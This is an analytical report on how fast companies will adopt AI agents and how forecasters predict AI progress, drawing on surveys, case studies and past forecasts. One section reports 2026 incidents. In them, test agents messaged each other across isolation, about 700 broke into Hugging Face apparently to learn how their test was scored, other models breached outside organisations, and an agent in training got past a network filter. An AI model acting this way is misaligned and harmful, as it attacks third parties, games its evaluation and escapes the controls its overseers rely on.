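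About 66% of firms using AI told the Census Bureau that it only helped with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. If 18% of all firms use AI, at most 34% of those have replaced any tasks, and 29% of that group have replaced more than a few, then fewer than 2% of American firms have replaced more than a few tasks with AI. Only about one in ten businesses answered the survey, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the error would have to be very large for such firms to be common.

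Use is also limited within firms. At the median service firm that uses AI in the New York region, 17% of workers use it. One firm in the region has AI handle incoming and outgoing invoices, which is the kind of company work the forecasts describe, but humans oversee it.

### Five years of the Census trend

The Census series is still the best one to project, because the Census Bureau asks a representative sample the same question every time. The share rose from 18% to 22% of firms in about eight months, or half a point a month. At that rate, it would rise another 30 points in 60 months, reaching 52% by mid-2031.

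New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point and slowly again at the end. The usual formula, the logistic curve, multiplies the odds of use by a fixed factor r in each period. With t in months:

odds(t) = odds(0) × r^(t/8)

share(t) = odds(t) / (1 + odds(t))

At 18% of firms, the odds are 0.18/0.82, or about 0.220. At 22% they are 0.282, so the ratio of the two, r, is about 1.285. Sixty months later the odds are 1.85, which corresponds to 65% of firms.

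Both results depend heavily on two rounded numbers. The true rise could be anywhere from three to five points, so the straight-line projection could be anywhere from 44% to 60%. Firms expect to add three more points in the next six months, which supports the middle of that range for now. Such plans have been fairly accurate so far. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched their expectations.

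The S-curve also assumes that every firm will use AI eventually. In the New York region, about half of the firms that don't use it said their type of work was not suited to AI. If half of today's non-users nationwide never adopted it, use would level off at 61%, and an S-curve with that ceiling would reach only 51% in mid-2031. Some of those firms will surely change their minds, particularly if a supplier adds AI to software they already use.

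Most American firms will therefore probably use AI for something by 2031. This gives little support to the boldest forecasts, because a firm counts as using AI even if it only drafts emails with it and never deploys an agent.

### Agents at large firms and the missing profits

In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said theirs was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" is the stage after experiments and pilots, but respondents decide what qualifies, and McKinsey doesn't ask how often a person checks the agent's work.

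The 40% figure counts respondents whose companies are scaling agents in at least one of 11 functions. No more than 12% of all respondents report scaling them in any single function, so most companies that scale agents seem to do it in only one or two. Small businesses are further behind. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners who use AI in the Goldman Sachs survey use chatbots, and 18% use agents.

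The effect on profits has not grown along with the use of agents. In a McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same as a year earlier. That figure includes contributions of any size, so the contributions could have grown while the share stayed flat. But the share who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and call its value significant has also stayed flat, at about 6%.

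Individual employees are much more positive, with 80% saying AI has made them more productive. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason not to treat the 80% as a measurement of productivity. Even real time savings may not improve a company's financial results, for instance if an employee who finishes a report an hour early spends the hour on something customers don't pay for. Companies also have to pay for the tools, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI.

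Managers have also overestimated how fast AI would replace staff. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, but 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. Layoffs because of AI are rare in the New York region too, though the share of AI-using service firms reporting them rose from 1% to 4%. Another 15% said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% said they had hired more.

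Nearly three-quarters of the 6% of respondents with large gains say their companies fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The group with large gains has only 92 respondents, and a well-run company may be better at both redesign and profit, so the survey can't show that redesign causes the gains. If it does, that would explain why adding an agent to an unchanged process often does little for earnings.

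### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output within 12 months with the help of AI. He would measure output by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and the company accepts into its product. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools.

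By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Not all of that increase is due to AI, since it includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company in those months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers in the same month whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of roughly 14% and 18%, though the 18% could be due to chance. Those methods treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI, which probably makes their estimates too low.

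The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, reaching roughly double after nine months. Code changes also got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work to meet the target. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. Many large companies, such as banks and insurers, depend on software written long before 2022.

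Spending on Claude Code grew about 20-fold, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew only 1.7-fold. At roughly $19 per pull request, Claude Code still costs little compared with an engineer's salary.

The biggest change was a shift from human towards automated review. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

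Part of this company's programming moved towards unattended work because reviewers could not keep up. Nearly a third of changes had no second reviewer, though the developer who requested the change may still have read it. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring. But an undetected security hole doesn't lead to a reversal, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

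### Why much more code becomes a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 paper by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, traced the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to the finished product. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install).

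Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with bottlenecks. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still decide what to build, review it and prepare the release. How much this matters depends on how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. Economists often describe this with a formula in which output Y depends on code X and human effort H. In its simplest form, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, it is:

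Y = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (ρ = −3), which means the two inputs are very poor substitutes. With equal weights, chosen only for illustration, output rises by 24% if H stays at 1 and X rises from 1 to 2.8. However large X gets, output never rises by more than 26%. The study's own model has several such stages in a row, but this example shows why a better code-writing agent adds almost nothing once people are the bottleneck.

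Automating the human stages too, as He's company did with review, raises H and makes additional code useful again. The estimate of 0.25 reflects how people and tools shared the work up to early 2026, and it would change if agents could test and release software reliably. Forecasts that agents will run a whole company function therefore depend most on agents improving at the stages where they are now weakest.

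More releases don't necessarily give users more of what they want, either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but no rise in total use of new apps in their first three months. Many of the additional apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, which may account for some of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

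### A customer-service reversal and a compiler

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm that replaced people with AI and then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing as much work as 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

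Klarna kept the assistant, which went on handling most chats, but the share of chats it handles can overstate how much of the work it does. Simple questions are the easiest to automate, which leaves people with the harder chats, including those in which an angry customer decides whether to leave. If that remaining third of chats takes three times as long on average, people still do 60% of the work.

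Agents have done better on some large projects with clear tests. In February 2026 Carlini, by then at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of roughly $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system, which very few compilers can do.

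Carlini put much of his effort into writing the tests and the software that kept the agents working. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, he gave them an established compiler to compare against, so that each could work on a different error. The new compiler still relied on the established one for a step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it produced slow programs. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones.

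A compiler suits agents unusually well because its correct behaviour is written down and decades of tests exist. Few company functions have a reference copy that already does the job perfectly. The project shows that agents can complete a very large piece of work for the price of a few weeks of an engineer's time, if somebody can specify the work this exactly.

### How long companies take to change

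The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that better models will change companies slowly. Invention, product development and adoption move at different speeds, and adoption depends on how fast organisations can change their rules, training and division of labour. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around small motors, which took decades. They expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

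Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) similarly argues that new software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use after it has become a solid product, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. His main software example is Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He thinks people mistake the pace of research, where improvements can arrive every six months, for the pace of deployment. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had thought the same about all his other examples.

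Linux is a rather favourable example for him, because it competed with operating systems that already worked and most users had little to gain from switching. The Census trend suggests that adoption will take less than his 20 years, but much more than five. If growth continues, 90% of firms would use AI by late 2035 on the S-curve or late 2037 on the straight line, 13 to 15 years after ChatGPT came out. Those dates are for any use of AI, and agents with real authority would presumably come later.

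Those who expect faster change reply that agents, unlike electric motors, don't need a new factory. An agent can read the same email, fill in the same forms and run the same programs as an employee, so a firm can start with one task without first replacing its accounting system. This is a strong argument that firms can start easily, but a weaker one that they can finish quickly. He's company already had all the software its agents needed, an unlimited budget and an order from top management, and its developers still took ten months to double their output, though that is very short by Brooks's standards.

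The other part of the reply is revenue. Late in 2025 Mint put worldwide AI revenue at about $50 billion a year and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the industry would need about $650 billion a year to justify its investments to 2030. Reaching that in five years requires growth of 67% a year, and growth has been faster than that so far. Reuters reported in August 2026, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies together now take in far more than the whole industry did a year earlier.

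Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not how widely it has spread. Spending per developer at He's company grew 20-fold in nine months, which raised AI revenue without any new company adopting AI. Across the industry, a minority of firms, many of them in software, could likewise be buying much more each month. That would fit the very fast growth in revenue, the moderate growth in the share of firms using AI, and the lack of change in the share that see it in their profits.

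The argument that new technology spreads slowly is strongest against claims about what most companies will do by 2031. It is much weaker against claims that agents will be able to run a company function, or that some companies will let them. Agents could be doing most of the customer support and software maintenance at a few hundred well-organised firms by then, and this would not contradict anything Brooks wrote.

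### Agents that reached outside their tests

Companies also have to decide how much they can trust an agent with access to their systems, and several incidents in 2026 made that decision harder. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

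OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause, which covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November suggests that this pause has at least partly ended, but it does not show which training runs have restarted.

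These incidents happened in training and in tests, and in several of the tests the agents were told to attack something. A company can't use them to estimate how often an agent that processes invoices will misbehave. They do show two weaknesses that can't be seen in an average error rate.

Copies of the same model can fail together. If 1,200 agents each fail independently on one task in 300, a company can expect about four failures each time all of them complete a task, which a small team can handle. If the failures share a cause, the company may see none for months and then 700 at once, much as Waymo's taxis all sent requests for help during the same power cut. Weekly checks on a sample of an agent's work give little protection against such a failure.

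The agents also got past barriers their developers had expected to hold. It is not enough to tell an agent to stay inside the test or to rely on a filter with a gap. A company that wants agents to work unattended has to restrict what their accounts and passwords can do, so that a misbehaving agent cannot reach the payroll or a customer's data. Many companies are far from that level of control. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of small-business owners who use AI had no formal policy even for how their employees may use it.

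The pauses lasted weeks or months and will hardly change a five-year forecast. The incidents could have a longer effect on what agents are allowed to do, because one serious breach by a customer's own agents could lead insurers and regulators to demand human approval for whole classes of action. Such a rule would have little effect on agents that work on code in a closed environment, where a company can test and undo their changes. But an agent that answers customers, issues refunds and signs up suppliers would need a person to approve its actions for much of the day, so the company would save less in wages.

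## What experts and forecasting panels predict

Current surveys and forecasting panels give median dates for human-level AI ranging from 2028 to 2098, mostly later than the dates AI companies give. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded. Few of the surveys and panels asked about particular jobs. The available answers cover research and software best and robots and personal assistants worst, so a date for "general AI" is a poor guide to when robots or personal assistants will arrive.

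### Human-level AI in 2032, 2042, 2050 or 2098

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked these groups about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

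Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, a condition that reports often omit. There is a 20% chance that it won't, so the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, or around 2057. The overall chance by 2039 is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). Medians from different people don't combine exactly like this, but the correction is roughly the right size.

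The definition of AGI is also so demanding that it would exclude a system that outdid nearly all researchers, programmers and support staff but not the best trial lawyers. A forecaster could therefore expect agents to run whole company functions in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050 without contradiction.

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, in December 2024, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The 2023 survey had put that date at 2047. But when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098.

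In late July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires software that passes a short list of tests, one of which is an old video game. The second also requires a robot that can assemble a model car from the instructions.

The earliest expert dates come from a survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology news site Cybernews in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about two-thirds of the researchers said AGI already exists (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%).

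| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | Software passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Cybernews, 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | Harder tests, including a robot that assembles a model car | October 2032 |
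| AI Impacts, researchers asked about tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | As above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, researchers asked about occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

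### How wording moves a date by 56 years

The two AI Impacts dates cannot both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later, and in the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked whether the respondents really expected people to have an AI that does everything better and leave it unused for generations.

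The order of the questions probably explains more of the gap than slow adoption does. Adoption should not matter, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. People in the occupations group first think about specific jobs, such as surgeon, and about a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a hard case in mind when they reach "all occupations". "Every task" brings no such specific example to mind. Each person sees only one version, so nobody has to notice the contradiction.

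For a five-year forecast, the early part of the range matters more than the median, and it also depends on how the question is worded. The 2023 answers to the tasks question alone imply a 20% chance of full automation by 2031. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* re-analyses the data by pooling both questions and averaging the answers differently. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. Pooling avoids picking whichever answer one prefers, but it averages two incompatible views, and perhaps nobody holds the resulting view. These surveys give no firm basis for putting the chance by 2031 at one in five, or for ruling it out.

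Readers can also misunderstand what a question measures. In LEAP's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The experts' figure for rapid progress was 23%. Readers took this for the probability of rapid progress, but the two are different. A panelist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid". The institute changed its wording after criticism, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The newer AGI question also depends on what the panel will agree on, but panelists give the probability of a majority, so it doesn't have the same flaw.

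OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, this measures expectations, not any acceleration of research. The question also left little room for a negative answer, since someone who expected the discovery in nine and a half years instead of ten would presumably say yes.

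### Old answers and missing respondents

The newest AI Impacts survey was almost two years old by late 2026. Its respondents answered before METR's time horizons rose twelvefold between early 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast for "every task" moved five years closer, to 2042, between October 2023 and December 2024, so the same researchers would probably give an earlier date today.

The low response rate is only a limited problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group pays respondents, sends reminders and keeps the invitation vague, so that people's opinions on AI risk don't affect whether they answer. For the 2023 survey, it also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents did. Women responded at about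 two-thirds of the average rate, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Both effects are too small to shift a median by decades.

More seriously, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes addresses. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic's staff and American adults answered the same questions, and shows how different the two groups' answers can be.

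| By 2030 | Anthropic staff | American public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% of adults |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work | Over half | 5% of workers |

Some of this difference arises because Anthropic employs many programmers, and programming is the job that agents do best. The staff also see unreleased models, so their answers are better informed than the public's. But their answers are also less independent, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and many employees will gain financially if progress is fast.

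Among experts, academics tend to be more sceptical than company researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when this would happen, and the academics more often doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. A survey's median forecast will therefore depend on which group it mostly reaches.

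### Software and research

Forecasts about a single job are easier to compare with evidence. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The experts' answer is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the long-run rate METR has measured. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, doubling would have to slow after 2026 to once every two and a half to three years. Some panelists may expect such a slowdown, and others may have answered each question separately without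 checking that their answers were consistent.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that figure doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours by early 2027. The experts' median of 2030 therefore looks much too late for software, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 looks cautious.

AI Futures, a small group that publishes its own forecasting model, defines an "Automated Coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition covers one job and, unlike most panel questions, includes an employer's decision. But the group's original model derived the date from METR's time horizons, so it shares the weaknesses of that trend and cannot serve as independent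 confirmation. The group has since become bolder, and its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Other forecasters give a rapid speed-up much lower odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI progress in the next few years could compress six years of advances, such as those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. If so, the superforecasters thought the speed-up was unlikely even in those scenarios.

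Experts expected much slower progress in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top journal, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) answered in August and September 2025, a year before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

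AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved about 25 years earlier, according to an AI Impacts post reproduced by DailyAI. A forecast that shifts this much in little more than a year is unstable and a weak basis for planning. Respondents may also have had little confidence in their answers, since in 2023 they skipped this question more than any other, and one in ten of those who saw it left it blank.

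### Office work and errands

For office work, LEAP asked what share of working hours in the United States generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public, according to Portfolio. These figures include minor help, such as a chatbot rewording an accountant's letter, so they don't show how many companies will hand their accounting over to AI.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030 would affect the economy. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, moderate progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher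 GDP growth, job losses from AI*, stresses instead that growth in the fastest scenarios could approach levels last seen around the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would work or look for work. Most respondents thus expect companies to take years to turn better models into output, which fits how slowly McKinsey's profit figures have moved.

Forecasters pay even less attention to personal assistants, although a study of people's preferences helps a little. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) described everyday situations and asked participants how much of each task they would want an AI agent to automate, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Comparatively few participants wanted to hand over a task completely. This suggests that the traveller in the flight example would like an agent to do much of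 the work but would still want a say in the booking.

Participants who trusted the agent one point more also wanted about half a point more automation. If trust causes this preference, a few years of reliable service could make people willing to delegate much more. But people who like automation may simply be more trusting, which would also explain the data.

### Household chores and robots

The most detailed expert forecast about housework is a 2023 study by Vili Lehdonvirta of Oxford and colleagues, *The future(s) of unpaid work*. They asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on each of 17 household tasks could be automated within ten years. The average estimate was 39%, ranging from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping.

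These percentages refer to time saved, not to the share of chores a robot will do from start to finish. At 39%, someone who spends half an hour tidying would save about 12 minutes and do the rest by hand. Grocery shopping probably ranked first because much of it needs no robot. An agent can fill a basket on a website, and a person delivers it. The study's forecast for the early 2030s is therefore mildly encouraging for assistants and less so for household robots.

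The experts' own lives also seem to have influenced their answers. People who understand robots don't necessarily know what a chore involves. The Japanese men among them were notably pessimistic about automating housework, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues relate to how little of it men in Japan do.

Business executives are more hopeful about robots in general than about humanoids. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 65% expected "physical AI", meaning machines that sense and act in the world, to reach scale within five years, but respondents expected humanoids to take about seven. Physical AI can reach scale through smarter robotic arms and carts in warehouses, without any robot that could work in a kitchen.

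Some specialists decline to give a date. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of progress depends on high-quality training data and on how well engineers combine AI models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. It describes humanoids as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, a narrower prospect than general-purpose robots.

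## How earlier five-year forecasts turned out

Forecasters have generally underestimated how well language models would do on tests and overestimated how well machines would work without a person's help. People have taken up chatbots faster than some forecasters expected, but companies have been slower to hand whole jobs over to AI.

### Large collections of old forecasts

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, checked past technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 of them specific enough to assess. A forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time, so a claim that robotics would become more important did not qualify. The team was able to verify 1,055 forecasts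 against later evidence.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested which of nine attributes made technology forecasts more accurate. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods rather than judgement, and when they were short-range rather than long-range. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is a reason to trust METR's trend lines more than a panel's median forecast for dates, at least while the trend holds.

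Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters predicted events too late as often as too early. This counts against the popular view that technology forecasts are nearly always too optimistic, although forecasts could still have been mostly too early in some fields and mostly too late in others.

Accuracy differs between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely in the last third of the century. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. One possible reason is that computer chips improved steadily for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

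In a long study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities of political and economic events and found that they were less accurate about events further in the future. The study is sometimes cited as evidence that five years is the limit of useful forecasting, but *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that it had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, adds that the loss of accuracy between short and long horizons was smaller than he had assumed.

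Muehlhauser is sceptical of the large collections too. He looked for a study of forecasts ten or more years ahead that avoided vague wording, missing probabilities and unfair comparisons, but found none. Most of the methods in Mullins's data beat a random guess, but Muehlhauser does not find this convincing because nobody knows how hard the original forecasts were. A forecaster can be right every time by making only easy predictions, such as that the world's population will grow.

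### Human-level AI and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts, also shows why the data need checking. It used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. About a third of the supposed experts' dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make the work sound important, though the forecaster may have retired by then.

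Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The comparison instead used a column for how each prediction was made, so Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

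When the groups are sorted correctly, 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The numbers are small, but people who work directly on human-level AI do seem more likely to predict that it is about 20 years away.

The error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument that experts forecast well when they soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters get that feedback when they predict a model's test score for next spring, but usually not when they predict human-level AI. One of their examples is John Storrs Hall's 2011 claim that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. When that decade ended in 2021, language models could barely write a working program.

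Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five famous predictions, including one made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. It again found that experts were overconfident and that models were more reliable than judgement alone.

### Radiologists, driverless cars and laundry

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His advice to stop training radiologists turned out much worse than his forecast of what deep learning could do. In a Swedish trial published in 2023, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as screening without it and cut the work of reading scans by 44%, though radiologists still made the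 decisions. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

Besides reading scans, a radiologist decides which scan a patient needs and explains the result to other doctors, and faster reading can lead hospitals to order more scans. The number of jobs can therefore stay the same or even rise when a system beats people at the most visible task in a job.

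Forecasts about driverless cars failed more completely. Brooks tracks 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. The executives had promised cars that need no human help, but Waymo's taxis still get help from remote staff.

Tesla scaled back even a forecast that looked less than three months ahead. In October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November the company planned to double its fleet of about 30, to about 60.

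Household robots are also late. When AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop employee within about five and a half years, or by early 2022. By 2025 several companies had shown robots folding clothes, but far more slowly than a shop employee.

### Mathematics, essays and code

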